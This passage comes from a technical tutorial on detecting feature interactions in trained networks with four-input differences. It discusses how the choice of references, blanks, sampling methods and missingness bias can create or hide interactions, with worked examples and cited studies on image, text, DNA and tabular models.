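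The ranking changed when Jumelet and Zuidema tested RoBERTa, a larger language model fine-tuned to judge whether English sentences are acceptable. With the same index, zeros scored 0.75, ahead of words sampled by frequency at 0.71 and the padding token at 0.67. This comparison is less conclusive because nobody knows which words interact inside RoBERTa, so the scores measure agreement with a grammatical analysis of each sentence, which the model may not follow. Even so, a reference that works well on one network may not work as well on another.

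### Sampling replacements from the data

An experimenter can draw many references from the data and average the results instead of using a single reference. The simplest way is to draw them independently of the remaining features. For each draw, the experimenter uses the values from one row of the data as the references and computes an ordinary four-input difference.

Averaging outputs over real values can give a different result from running the network once on the average value. In the earlier example of ReLU(a + b − 1), the interaction at (1, 1) was undetectable with references of 0.5, which is the mean if a and b are each 0 or 1 equally often. The four possible pairs of real references give differences of 1, 0, 0 and 0. If the pairs are equally likely, the average difference is 0.25, so sampling real values reveals the interaction.

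Using sampled rows takes more computation than using a fixed reference. With a fixed reference, testing one pair of features takes four runs of the network, one for each input. With 512 sampled rows, the number Fumagalli and colleagues used in their experiments, it takes 1,537 runs, one for the full input and 512 for each of the other three.

Independent sampling can also create impossible inputs, such as Oh's ten-year-old with a mortgage. The alternative, conditional sampling, draws the missing features from cases that match the features still present, so if the age is ten, every sampled mortgage is zero. Researchers disagree about which method is right. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives an example that shows why the choice matters.

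Suppose that a network computes f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ and ignores x₂ completely. In the data, both features are 0 half the time and both are 1 the other half, so they are always equal. For the input (1, 1), the two methods give these average outputs:

| Features kept | Independent sampling | Conditional sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x₁ only | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ only | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
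| Four-input difference | 0 | −0.5 |

When only x₂ is kept, independent sampling fills in x₁ with 0 or 1 at random, but conditional sampling always fills in 1, because x₁ equals x₂ in the data. Conditional sampling therefore makes x₂ appear to affect the output and interact with x₁, although the network never uses x₂. Fumagalli and colleagues show that under conditional sampling, even a purely linear function can have a nonzero interaction if its features are correlated. In one of their simulations, a feature that the target function didn't use had as large a standalone effect as the others when all the correlations were 0.9.

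A nonzero difference under conditional sampling is not evidence against additivity. Conditional sampling fills in different values of x₁ depending on whether x₂ is present, so the terms of an additive function no longer cancel.

Janzing and colleagues defend independent sampling with a causal argument. A network's inputs cause its output, however the things they represent affect one another in the world. Measuring the effect of one input therefore means setting its value and leaving the other inputs unchanged, even if in reality they would have changed with it. They aimed this argument partly at SHAP, a popular software package for explaining predictions. SHAP was defined in theory using conditional sampling, but its code used independent sampling as an approximation. They considered the approximation the correct method and attempts to improve it a mistake.

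The objection about impossible inputs still has some force. On the data above, where the two features are always equal, the network that computes x₁ and one that computes x₁x₂ give identical outputs. Independent sampling yields a difference of 0 for the first and 0.5 for the second, because it also includes the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1). Conditional sampling uses only inputs that occur in the data, so it yields −0.5 for both. Only the impossible inputs show that the first network is additive and the second is not. But the training data do not determine the outputs for those inputs, and the distinction does not affect predictions as long as new data follow the same pattern.

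In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that the right way to replace an absent feature depends on the question. Their experiments concern the credit given to single features, but the same reasoning applies to interactions. In the first experiment, a model predicted whether borrowers would default. The researchers ranked each applicant's features by importance, once using independent sampling and once using conditional sampling, then set them to the mean one at a time, from the top of each ranking. The predicted risk fell much further with the ranking from independent sampling, because conditional sampling had given credit to features that the model did not use. Independent sampling therefore suits applicants who want to change the bank's decision, because they need to know which features the model uses.

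In their second experiment, Chen and colleagues wanted to learn about biology. They used measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. The model they trained tended to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the rest, even if one of the others was the true cause. Conditional sampling spread the credit over the whole group and recovered more of the 40 genes.

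Conditional sampling can also reveal indirect use of a feature. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index was not an input, but it received credit under conditional sampling because it correlates with the inputs. The same method might show that a model's predictions track a protected characteristic that its developers left out.

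Conditional sampling is difficult because it requires a model of how the features depend on one another. Exact matches for a row with many columns are rare, so researchers assume a normal distribution or train another network to generate the missing values. Errors in that model cause errors in the measured effect. *Relative Feature Importance* (2020) offers a compromise, in which the replacement depends only on a chosen set of the other features. For example, an experimenter could sample mortgages that are consistent with age but not necessarily with income. The choice of set determines what it means for a feature to be relevant.

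### When absence is evidence

Most of these replacements are meant to be neutral, but a network can use the absence of something as evidence, just as a doctor can rule out a disease because a symptom is missing. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, say that a neuron encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept to an input lowers the neuron's activation while the rest of the input stays the same.

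They show how to build such a neuron by combining a negative weight from a neuron that detects the concept with a source of positive activation, which can be a different concept or a bias. For example, let p be 1 if an image shows features of an Irish setter, and q be 1 if it shows features of a spaniel. The unit ReLU(p − q) is active only when p = 1 and q = 0. With zeros as references, its four-input difference is 0 − 1 − 0 + 0 = −1. If a bias supplies the positive activation, as in ReLU(1 − q), the unit is fully active on an empty input.

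A network can encode a feature's absence without an interaction, as in the additive function 1 + p − q. But the output for "neither feature" may then include evidence that the network draws from the missing features, so it is not necessarily a neutral starting point.

Hesse and colleagues looked for this behaviour in three image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For each channel in the last layer before classification, they took the 100 images that activated it most and pasted a patch of 48 by 48 pixels into a random corner of each. The patch was either chosen at random or among those that activated the channel least. In the network VGG19, the average activation was 2.98 without a patch, 2.68 with a random patch and 0.94 with a least-activating patch. In ResNet-50, the averages were 0.18, 0.16 and 0.03.

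Least-activating patches had a significantly different effect from random ones in all 512 channels of VGG19, in 2,036 of 2,048 channels of ResNet-50 and in 615 of 768 neurons of a vision transformer. In several channels that Hesse and colleagues examined more closely, the least-activating patches showed parts of related classes. For instance, features of the Leonberger, another dog breed, suppressed a channel that helped to identify border collies.

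The effect on predictions is harder to isolate. Pasting eight least-activating patches along the border of images that ResNet-50 had classified correctly changed the prediction in 84% of cases, compared with 8% for random patches. The least-activating patches may have done this largely by adding positive evidence for another class. When the researchers prevented any neuron's activation from rising above its original level, the rates fell to 8.2% for least-activating patches and 3.5% for random ones. Suppression alone therefore changes some predictions, but far fewer than the patches changed when activations could also rise.

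Another experiment shows how this can mislead someone who uses blanks. The researchers trained a network on images of skin lesions in which every benign case had a colourful patch and no malignant case did. During training, they penalised the network for using the patch as evidence that a lesion was benign. It still classified only 17% of malignant lesions correctly when they had a patch, compared with 88% when they did not. The network had learned to treat a missing patch as a sign of malignancy, so covering the patch in a benign image would give it evidence that the lesion was malignant.

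The material used to cover a region can also carry information. Hesse and colleagues note that black pixels can be meaningful themselves in natural photographs, and that filling a gap with other content may introduce new concepts.

### Inserting motifs into shuffled DNA

Starting from neutral inputs and adding the features, as is common in DNA research, can avoid some of these problems. Proteins that control genes attach to short patterns of DNA letters called motifs, and two such proteins may work together. *inMOTIFin* (Ferenc, Martini and colleagues, 2025) presents software for inserting motifs into sequences and demonstrates it on a small neural network. The network takes 200 DNA letters as input and has three output neurons, one each for the GATA motif, the TAL motif and the two together.

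They first made 1,000 background sequences by shuffling real DNA. They then made three altered versions of the set, one with a GATA motif in each sequence, one with a TAL motif and one with both. This produces the four inputs needed for each background s:

f(s with both) − f(s with GATA) − f(s with TAL) + f(s).

Every position still holds an ordinary DNA letter, so the test needs no special placeholder. Comparing each sequence with its own background removes any constant effect of that background, and averaging over 1,000 backgrounds makes the result depend less on any one of them. Ferenc and colleagues measured the average change from the background for each of the three altered sets. Subtracting the two single-motif changes from the change for both motifs gives the average four-input difference.

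They placed single motifs at the centre of the sequence but pairs at random positions. If the network's response depends on position, comparing the two would mix the effect of position with the interaction. For this test, it would be better to choose two sites for each background and keep each motif's site and letters the same whenever it appears.

Inserting a motif also overwrites part of the background. *DART-Eval* (2024), a set of tests for DNA language models, controls for this by inserting a shuffled version of the motif at the same place. In a test of two motifs, the sequence with only GATA would then have a shuffled TAL motif at the second site. All four sequences would have the same two sites overwritten with the same letters, differing only in their order.

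The backgrounds may also already contain the motif. *A mechanistically interpretable neural network for regulatory genomics* (2024) estimates that a six-letter motif, such as GATA, would occur by chance in more than 12% of its random backgrounds. If a second copy of the motif has no further effect, the four-input difference for such a background is zero, because GATA is in effect present in all four sequences. With 12% of backgrounds affected, the average interaction would be about 12% too small. Searching the backgrounds for both motifs and discarding any that contain either prevents this.

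### Matching the reference to the question

The experimenter should fix the reference, like the output scale, before seeing the results. The table lists a suitable reference for each main question.

| Question | Reference | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Is the network additive over the range of the data? | Several real values, or independent samples | Use references that differ from the value under test, and look at individual differences as well as the average |
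| What changes when one particular value replaces another? | The other value | Apply the result only to that pair of values |
| How does the network respond when a word or image region is hidden? | A mask or blank that it met in training | Check that the network responds to it as an absence |
| What happens if a word is left out of a sentence? | Deletion | Allow for changes in word order and length |
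| What do two patterns add to a neutral input? | Shuffled backgrounds | Keep the positions fixed, and insert shuffled patterns as a control |
| What do the predictions reveal about a feature through its correlations? | Conditional samples | Do not treat a nonzero difference as an interaction inside the network |
| Is a pair of features worth studying further? | Zero or the mean | Repeat with a second reference before ruling out an interaction |

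## Checking whether the network treats the blank as an absence

A four-input difference computed with blanks measures the interaction between two features only if the network responds to a blank as it would to missing information. Good accuracy on real data does not guarantee this, because two networks can give the same output for every real input but different outputs for blanks.

### Networks that differ only on blanks

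Networks usually receive a categorical feature, such as a DNA letter, as a one-hot block. The block has one input unit for each possible value, and in every real input exactly one unit is 1 and the rest are 0. Experimenters often blank such a feature by setting the whole block to zero.

Suppose we add a number k to every weight from one block into a hidden unit and subtract k from that unit's bias. On a real input, one unit of the block is on, so the two changes cancel and the hidden unit's sum stays the same. On an all-zero block, the weights contribute nothing, so the sum falls by k.

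For example, suppose two features have two values each and the output is ReLU(u + v + bias). The first feature contributes u, which is 0 for its first value and 1 for its second. The second feature contributes v in the same way, but its weights differ between the two networks below.

| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Network one: v = (0, 1), bias 0 | Network two: v = (3, 4), bias −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First value | First value | 0 | 0 |
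| Second value | First value | 1 | 1 |
| First value | Second value | 1 | 1 |
| Second value | Second value | 2 | 2 |
| Second value | Blank | 1 | 0 |
| Blank | Second value | 1 | 1 |
| Blank | Blank | 0 | 0 |

The two networks compute the same additive function on real inputs. If an experimenter starts from each feature's second value and uses blanks, network one gives 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0, but network two gives 2 − 0 − 1 + 0 = 1, a false interaction. The shifts from blanking would cancel without the ReLU, but blanking feature 2 lowers network two's sum to 1 + 0 − 3 = −2, which the ReLU raises to 0.

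Blanks can also hide a real interaction. With v = (−1, 0) and a bias of 0, the outputs on real inputs are 0, 0, 0 and 1, so the network computes AND and the interaction is 1. With all-zero blanks, the measured interaction is 1 − 1 − 0 + 0 = 0.

Posfai, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Gauge fixing for sequence-function relationships*, use the term "gauge freedoms" for changes to a model's parameters that leave all its predictions the same. They write one additive model of how strongly a bacterial protein binds to DNA in three equivalent ways. The constant term is the average activity over all sequences in one version, the activity of a natural binding site in another, and the highest possible activity in the third. An all-zero sequence would leave only the constant, so the same model would predict average, natural or maximal binding depending on which version was used.

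Plain gradient descent leaves k at the value set by the random starting weights, because the loss on real inputs does not depend on k and so its gradient has no component in that direction. A penalty on large weights does select a value, but Posfai and colleagues show that this value depends on the form of the penalty.

Majdandzic, Rajesh and Koo (2023), in *Correcting gradient-based interpretations of deep neural networks for genomics*, found evidence of this arbitrariness in networks trained on DNA. They measured the angle between the gradient at each position and the plane in which the block's values add up to 1, where all real inputs lie. The angle exceeded 30 degrees at about 20–40% of positions, and larger random starting weights made the problem worse. Test accuracy can't reveal the problem, because the test sequences lie in the same plane. Tests that swap one real letter for another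 avoid it, because the changed sequences also lie in that plane.

Filling the block with frequencies, such as 0.5 and 0.5, removes this ambiguity. The block's values then add up to 1, so the added k and the subtracted k cancel, and both networks in the table give 2 − 1.5 − 1.5 + 1 = 0. But no training example contains half of one letter and half of another, so a network with more hidden units could still respond arbitrarily to the mixture.

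A mask token that never appeared in training is no safer, because its vector may still hold its random starting values. *Representable but Unlearned* (Khodagholi and Yousefi, 2026) describes a similar case in a network that predicts how well short RNA strands silence genes. The network had 8,192 parameters for kinds of connection that never occurred in the training data, so their values could not affect any prediction on that data.

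### Missingness bias in image classifiers

In image classifiers, blanks can push predictions towards particular classes. Jain, Salman and colleagues studied this form of missingness bias in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) by removing 16-by-16-pixel patches from ImageNet photographs. They compared a convolutional network, ResNet-50, with a vision transformer, ViT-S. A convolutional network slides filters across the whole image and needs a colour for every pixel, so the researchers blacked out the removed patches. A vision transformer turns each patch into a token, a vector that also encodes the patch's position, so the researchers could drop the tokens of the removed patches and run the network on the rest.

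As the researchers blacked out more patches, ResNet-50's predictions concentrated on a few unrelated classes, including maze, crossword puzzle and carton. A photograph with black squares scattered over it looks somewhat like a crossword, so the network was probably responding to the pattern of blanks. Its predictions changed quickly even when the researchers removed the least relevant patches first. With a quarter of the image gone, the predictions had little to do with its content. The vision transformer with dropped tokens kept most of its predictions, and those that changed usually moved to a related class.

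This comparison changes both the network and the blank. To separate their effects, Jain and colleagues also tested the vision transformer with blacked-out pixels. It showed much less bias than ResNet-50, but more than it did with dropped tokens, so both the architecture and the blank contributed to the difference.

For ResNet-50, the dataset's mean colour, a random colour for each image and a random colour for each pixel all gave results close to those for black. Blurring reduced the bias but did not remove the information, because people could still roughly recognise images that were blurred all over.

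The bias also affected explanations. LIME, a popular explanation method, removes many random sets of image regions and fits a linear model to the network's outputs, which gives each region a score. When Jain and colleagues ran it on ResNet-50 with eight blank colours, the top-scoring regions for different colours agreed little more than random choices would. The scores for the vision transformer with dropped tokens agreed perfectly because dropping a token involves no colour, so their agreement is not evidence that they are accurate.

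Missingness bias does not necessarily cause a false interaction. Suppose that a network is additive, and that blanks shift its logit difference by an amount that depends only on how many there are. The full input has no blanks, two of the inputs have one, and the last has two. The shifts therefore add

shift for no blanks − 2 × shift for one blank + shift for two blanks

to the four-input difference. If each blank shifts the logit difference by 1, the total is 0 − 2 + 2 = 0. If one blank shifts it by 1 and two shift it by 4, the total is 0 − 2 + 4 = 2. What matters is whether the bias grows in proportion to the number of blanks.

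### Measuring the shift in predictions

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, describe a vision transformer that correctly found a tumour in a brain scan. After they masked irrelevant parts of the image, it predicted "healthy", although the tumour was still visible.

To measure such shifts over a dataset, they count how often the network predicts each class, with and without blanks. If p_c is the share of clean inputs that the network assigns to class c, and q_c is the share of blanked inputs, the missingness bias is the Kullback–Leibler divergence

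Σ_c q_c log(q_c / p_c).

The divergence is zero when the shares are the same. If a network predicts "healthy" for half of the clean scans and for 80% of the blanked ones, the divergence is 0.8 log 1.6 + 0.2 log 0.4 = 0.19, using natural logarithms.

The divergence can be zero even if individual predictions change. If the network switches as many predictions from "healthy" to "tumour" as from "tumour" to "healthy", the share of each class stays the same. The divergence can also be positive when the network correctly treats the blank as missing information. Suppose that 60% of scans are healthy and an experimenter blanks the whole image. Such a network will give "healthy" a probability of 0.6 every time, so its top class is always "healthy", and the divergence is log(1/0.6) = 0.51.

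Averaging the predicted probabilities avoids the second problem. If a network gives the correct probability of each class given the visible parts of the image, its average prediction over many scans equals the true class frequencies, however much of each scan the experimenter blanks at random. In the example, the average for "healthy" would stay at 0.6. A drift in these averages is therefore better evidence of bias than a drift in the top class. Networks often fail such tests. *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) reports that the blanks and other alterations used to explain predictions systematically make a model's probabilities unreliable.

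### Correcting the logits

Sridhar and colleagues correct the network's output instead of changing the blank. Their method, MCal, leaves the network as it is and replaces its vector of logits z with Wz + b, where W is a matrix and b is a vector. They choose W and b so that the corrected prediction on a blanked input matches the class the network predicted for the clean input as closely as possible. With two classes, W and b contain only six numbers in total. Because the bias caused by blanking varies with the share of features blanked, they recommend fitting a separate correction for each share.

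MCal was tested on eight medical datasets. A vision transformer classified brain scans, chest X-rays and images of breast tissue, with black patches as the blanks. The language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered two sets of medical questions, with the string "UNKWORDS" as the blank. XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, made predictions from three tables of patient data, with column means as the blanks.

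On the chest X-rays, MCal reduced the divergence from 0.170 to 0.009, compared with 0.027 after fine-tuning the network on blanked images. On a breast cancer table, it reduced the divergence from 0.102 to 0.00002. Fine-tuning did better on the brain scans, reducing the divergence to 0.0007. The X-ray results also weaken the case for dropping tokens, because a vision transformer modified to ignore the missing patches still had a divergence of 0.150.

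These gains show that blanked inputs produce a more normal mix of predictions after the correction, but not that a four-input difference computed from the corrected logits is right. If the same W and b apply to all four inputs, b cancels and the correction multiplies the vector of four-input differences by W. An additive network stays additive, but a false interaction like the one in network two remains unless W maps it to zero.

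A single correction can introduce an interaction into a logit difference that had none. Suppose the logits of two classes both have an interaction of 5, which cancels in their difference. If W multiplies one logit by 1 and the other by 0.8, the interactions become 5 and 4, and the logit difference has an interaction of 1.

In the earlier example, shifts of 1 and 4 caused a false interaction, which separate corrections for one and two blanks could remove if they subtracted exactly those amounts. But MCal is designed to restore the clean prediction, and this can distort a test that was already correct. For example, let the logit difference be z = 3a + b, where a and b are now independent features, each equally likely to be −1 or 1, and let 0 be the blank. The network is additive and the blank is neutral, so at (1, 1) the test correctly gives 4 − 3 − 1 + 0 = 0.

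Because 3a outweighs b, the clean prediction depends only on a. If the experimenter blanks b, z is 3 or −3 and always favours the clean prediction. If the experimenter blanks a, z is 1 or −1 and favours the clean prediction only half the time. The correction for one blank must be the same in both cases, and the best fit multiplies z by about 0.87. With both features blanked, z is 0 and needs no correction. The test then gives 4 − 2.61 − 0.87 + 0 = 0.52, an interaction that comes entirely from the correction.

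Correcting the full inputs as well would not solve this. The full inputs already give the clean prediction, so the fit would keep improving as the scale of z increased. An experimenter who uses corrected logits should therefore also report the uncorrected result and treat the corrected network as a different function.

### Checks to run before trusting a blank

The quickest check is to blank every feature and look at the output. For a classifier, the probabilities should be close to the class frequencies in the training data. A confident prediction means that the network uses the blanks, or the absence of features, as evidence, as in the skin-lesion network that treated a missing patch as a sign of malignancy. Passing this check does not rule out a false interaction, because networks one and two both return 0 when every feature is blank, yet one of them gives a false interaction.

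Next, the experimenter should blank a growing share of the features at random and track the average probabilities, the divergence and the number of changed predictions. Repeating this with the least relevant features first helps separate the effect of the blank from the loss of useful information. For a four-input difference, the shifts from one and two blanks matter most, because it never uses more than two at once. A network that behaves strangely with half of the image missing may still respond sensibly when only two small patches are blanked.

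The next step is to compute the four-input difference with several kinds of blank. If the results disagree, either there is a genuine interaction or at least one blank has a problem. Agreement is more convincing if the blanks are of very different kinds, such as a black patch, a blurred patch and a dropped token. Black and the mean colour may give the same result only because they cause the same bias, as they did in ResNet-50.

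In *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values*, Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2021) define the best blank as, roughly, the one that produces the fewest interactions. They reason that a poor blank leaves part of a joint effect in place, which then looks like additional effects of smaller sets of features. This happened earlier with the product ab, where standalone effects appeared when the references changed from 0 to 1.

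Their experiments also suggest that no common blank works best everywhere. They masked parts of 20 images from each of two datasets and added up the sizes of the remaining interactions, including those among three or more regions. They then subtracted the total for an image of random noise and divided the result by the total for the original image. Lower scores are better.

| Blank | MNIST (handwritten digits) | CIFAR-10 (small photographs) |
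|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.17 | 0.66 |
| Mean | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Blur | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| Conditional sampling | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Learned by Ren and colleagues | 0.22 | 0.12 |

The learned blanks score best, but using them to test additivity is circular, because choosing a blank that reduces interactions makes any network look more additive. For the AND network with v = (−1, 0), the criterion would rank the all-zero blank above the first real values because that blank hides the interaction. Learned blanks may still be useful for dividing credit between features, which is what Ren and colleagues designed them for.

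Repeating the test with real values instead of blanks as references gives stronger evidence. If blanks produce an interaction but every choice of real values gives zero, the interaction depends on the blanks, as in network two. If real values give a clear interaction, the features interact regardless of how the network treats blanks.

The experimenter should also confirm that the values still differ after preprocessing. In the RNA study by Khodagholi and Yousefi, a preprocessing step set some input columns to zero and merged 165 measured conditions into 90 distinct inputs. Swapping two conditions that had become the same input would not have changed the output, whatever the network had learned.

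### Training with random masking

An experimenter who can retrain the network can make blanks familiar by hiding random features during training. Jain and colleagues retrained both of their networks with half of the patches removed from each image. After retraining, ResNet-50's predictions changed much less often when patches were removed. The vision transformer, run with the removed patches' tokens dropped, behaved much as before.

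In the example of the two ReLU networks, masking during training determines k. Suppose that the two values of each feature are equally likely and independent, and that training minimises squared error while sometimes blanking one or both features. The best output for an input with blanks is then the average of the target outputs over the values the blanked features might have had. This is 1.5 when one feature has its second value and the other is blank, and 1 when both are blank. Only u = v = (−0.5, 0.5) with a bias of 1 gives all these outputs, and the four-input difference is 2 − 1.5 − 1.5 + 1 = 0.

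If the features are correlated, however, a network trained with masks learns to infer a missing feature from the others, so blanking has the same effect as conditional sampling. In the example from Janzing and colleagues, the correct output is x₁, and x₁ and x₂ are always equal. A network trained without masks could ignore x₂, but one trained with masks has to use x₂ whenever x₁ is blank, so at (1, 1) blanking gives the same difference of −0.5 as conditional sampling. This is how the retrained network responds to blanks, but the difference results from the correlation between the features and isn't evidence of how the original network combines them.

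Retraining also changes the function under study. Jain and colleagues warn that a retrained model is a surrogate, and that findings about it might not hold for the original. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) raises a similar objection to training a new model on each subset of features.

A compromise is to retrain only the last layer. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025) proposes this for testing explanations because doing so keeps the original network's hidden layers. But the new logits are different weighted sums of the hidden values, so interactions can still appear or disappear.

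Masking is most useful when the network under study was already trained with it, or when the developers will deploy a version retrained with it. The number of masked features should vary between training examples and include zero, one and two. If every training image is missing half its patches, the full image becomes an unfamiliar input too.

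## Measuring the interaction over many inputs

A four-input difference compares one input with one reference, and it can be zero even if the network combines its features jointly. For example, let a and b each take the values 0, 1 and 2, and let f(a, b) = a + b, with 4 added only when a = 1 and b = 2.

| | b = 0 | b = 1 | b = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| a = 1 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| a = 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

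At (2, 2), references of 0 give 4 − 2 − 2 + 0 = 0. References of 1 give 4 − 3 − 7 + 2 = −4, because one of the half-replaced inputs is (1, 2), where the extra 4 applies. An experimenter who used only references of 0 at this input would miss the interaction.

There are 81 ways to choose an input and a reference from this grid, and 16 of them give a nonzero difference. Ten random choices would all give zero about 11% of the time. If only 1% of choices show an interaction, an experimenter needs about 300 random choices for a 95% chance of detecting it at least once.

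### Sampling inputs and references

In a network with many features, testing each feature against all the others before testing pairs saves time. The experimenter draws an input x and a reference row r from the data, swaps feature i between them, computes the difference D_i(x, r), and repeats this for many inputs and references. A feature that interacts with any other produces a nonzero D_i somewhere, so the experimenter can set aside features whose differences are all negligible. For each pair of remaining features, the experimenter then replaces one, the other, and both with their values in r, leaving the rest of x unchanged.

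Oh tested this two-stage procedure on random forests and boosted trees, with five interacting pairs hidden among 10 to 200 features. Ranking the features by the average size of D_i and keeping the top 12 retained all ten interacting features every time. With 50 features, the procedure found as many of the true pairs as testing every pair did, and took 4 seconds per input instead of 41. But keeping 12 features was barely enough to include all ten. When the number of interacting features is unknown, a cut-off based on the size of the differences is safer than keeping a fixed number of features.

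There are three common ways to average the differences. The signed mean keeps their signs, the mean absolute value drops them, and the mean square squares each difference before averaging. In the example, eight of the 81 choices give +4, eight give −4, and the rest give 0. The signed mean is therefore 0, the mean absolute value is 0.79, and the mean square is 3.16.

The differences cancel because exchanging the values of a between the input and the reference reverses the sign of the difference. If the features are independent, and inputs and references come from the same distribution, both versions are equally likely, so the signed mean over all choices is zero for every function. A signed mean is informative when the input stays fixed and only the reference varies. Over the nine possible references, the mean is 1.78 for the input (1, 2), −0.89 for (2, 2) and 0.44 for (0, 0).

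The mean absolute value, by contrast, can overstate the interaction, because trained networks usually contain small accidental interactions that add up when their signs are removed. *Learning Global Pairwise Interactions with Bayesian Neural Networks* (Cui, Marttinen and Kaski, 2019) proposes a compromise, which is to divide the inputs into clusters of similar cases, take the signed mean within each cluster, and average the absolute values of these means. Accidental effects tend to cancel within a cluster, while a real interaction usually keeps the same sign there. The result equals the absolute value of the overall signed mean if there is only one cluster, and the mean absolute value if each input has its own cluster. The paper averages second derivatives, but the same grouping works for four-input differences.

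The mean square gives more weight to large differences. If the features are independent, it equals four times the variance that the interaction contributes to the output. In the example, this variance is 3.16 / 4 = 0.79, which is 21% of the total variance of 3.80. Its square root, 0.89, is a typical size of the interaction in the units of the output.

*ORACLE* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) estimates a similar root-mean-square value by dividing each feature's range into bins and fitting a table of joint effects to the network's outputs. The table is easy to plot as a map of where two features interact. But each cell is an average, so an interaction that changes sign inside a bin can cancel out.

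### Partial dependence and the H-statistic

A network's partial dependence on a feature is the network's average output when an experimenter sets that feature to a given value in every row of the data and leaves the other features unchanged. Plotting this average against the value gives a curve. For partial dependence on two features, the experimenter sets both, and the plot is a surface.

Let F_j and F_k be the partial dependence on features j and k, and F_jk the partial dependence on both, each shifted to have a mean of zero. If the features do not interact, F_jk is the sum of F_j and F_k. Friedman's H-statistic measures the departure from this sum over the rows of the data:

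H²_jk = Σ [F_jk − F_j − F_k]² / Σ F_jk².

In the example, with all nine inputs equally common, H² is 0.79 / 3.80 = 0.21 and H is 0.46. A second version tests whether feature j interacts with any other feature. It compares the full output with the sum of two partial dependences, one on feature j and one on all the other features.

Partial dependence can hide even a strong effect. In *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013) simulated data in which the outcome falls by 5 per unit of x₂ when x₃ is negative and rises by 5 per unit otherwise. They trained boosted trees on these data, and the partial dependence on x₂ was almost flat. They propose drawing a separate curve for every row of the data instead. If the model is additive in the feature, the curves are parallel. The four-input difference D_i(x, r) is the gap between the curves for x and r at the value x_i,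 minus the gap at r_i.

They also applied the method to a small neural network that predicted tasters' scores for 5,000 white wines from their chemistry. The average curve rose steadily with pH. The individual curves mostly rose for high-alcohol wines but fell over most of the pH range for many low-alcohol wines.

The H-statistic can detect the interaction between x₂ and x₃ in the simulated data because F_jk keeps both features, but it averages over every other feature. For example, if f = abc and each feature is equally likely to be −1 or 1, the interaction difference f(1, 1, c) − f(1, −1, c) − f(−1, 1, c) + f(−1, −1, c) is 4 when c = 1 and −4 when c = −1. Averaging f over c gives 0 for every a and b, so the pairwise statistic misses the interaction. The version that tests a against all the other features detects it, giving the maximum value of 1.

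H² can also miss interactions when features are correlated. In the data of Janzing and colleagues, where two binary features are always equal, the numerator of H² is zero for every function, including ab. This is because the statistic evaluates the surface only at (0, 0) and (1, 1), where the sum of the two separate curves matches it exactly. The four-input difference for ab between these two inputs is 1, so it does detect the interaction.

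The statistic can also be high when an interaction hardly matters. Inglis, Parnell and Hurley (2021), in *Visualizing Variable Importance and Variable Interaction Effects in Machine Learning Models*, point out that if two features barely affect the output, the denominator is close to zero and small fluctuations produce a high H. This may explain a result in *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure* (2018). In simulated data where x₁ and x₂ interact, the pairs with the highest H were x₈ with x₉ and x₇ with x₁₀, although none of these four features affected the outcome.

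Oh found a similar problem in tests on simulated data with known interactions. When H ranked the pairs, the share of truly interacting pairs in the top places was 100% for random forests, 54% for boosted trees and 15% for neural networks. Ranking by the average size of the pairwise four-input differences put the truly interacting pairs first every time on the same models, so the statistic caused the poor rankings, not the models.

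Inglis and colleagues avoid the small denominator by using only the square root of the average squared numerator, which is in the units of the output. For classifiers, they compute it from logits. Correlated features can still produce large values. The statistic is also slow to compute, because the number of network runs for each pair grows with the square of the number of rows.

There is no agreed scale for judging H. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (2023) describes H as lying between 0 and 1 but says it is unclear which values count as high or low. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Survival Analysis* (2024) adds that H can exceed 1 and that estimates from a subsample of rows can be unstable. H is therefore more useful for choosing which feature pairs to examine than for deciding whether a network is additive.

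### How a feature acts in one prediction

Very different behaviour can produce the same average interaction. Oh's method gives more detail about a single prediction by keeping the separate effects that make up the interaction. It runs the model on the four inputs of D_i(x, r) for each reference row r and averages the effects over the references. A is the standalone effect of feature i, B is its in-context effect, and D = B − A is the interaction. C, the effect of the remaining features, is the output for x with feature i taken from r, minus the output for r.

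These averages determine one of six labels. The rules apply in the order shown, and the first match decides.

| Label | Rule | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Inactive | A and B are both at most τ in size | The feature has no relevant effect |
| Standalone | D is at most τ in size, or at most κ times the larger of A and B in size | The effect is about the same alone and in context |
| Reversed | A and B both exceed τ in size and have opposite signs | The context reverses the effect |
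| Amplified | B is larger than A in size | The context strengthens the effect |
| Redundant | C has the same sign as A and is at least half the size of D | The other features already supply much of the lost effect |
| Gated | No other rule applies | The context weakens the effect without replacing it |

The threshold τ is the smallest effect the user considers relevant. Oh sets τ to a tenth of the standard deviation of the model's output and κ to 0.1.

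At (2, 2) in the first example, feature a has A = 0.56, B = −0.33 and D = −0.89. With τ = 0.20, its label is "reversed". On average, a = 2 raises the output, but it lowers the output when b is 2, because a = 1 would have added the extra 4. The single test with references of 0 did not show this reversal.

AND and OR can produce the same interaction for opposite reasons, as in the earlier example, but they differ in C. Suppose each feature is on half the time, independently of the other. The table shows the effects of the first feature, which is on in both cases.

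| Rule and input | A | B | C | D | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR, both features on | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 | Redundant |
| AND, only the first feature on | 0.25 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 | Gated |

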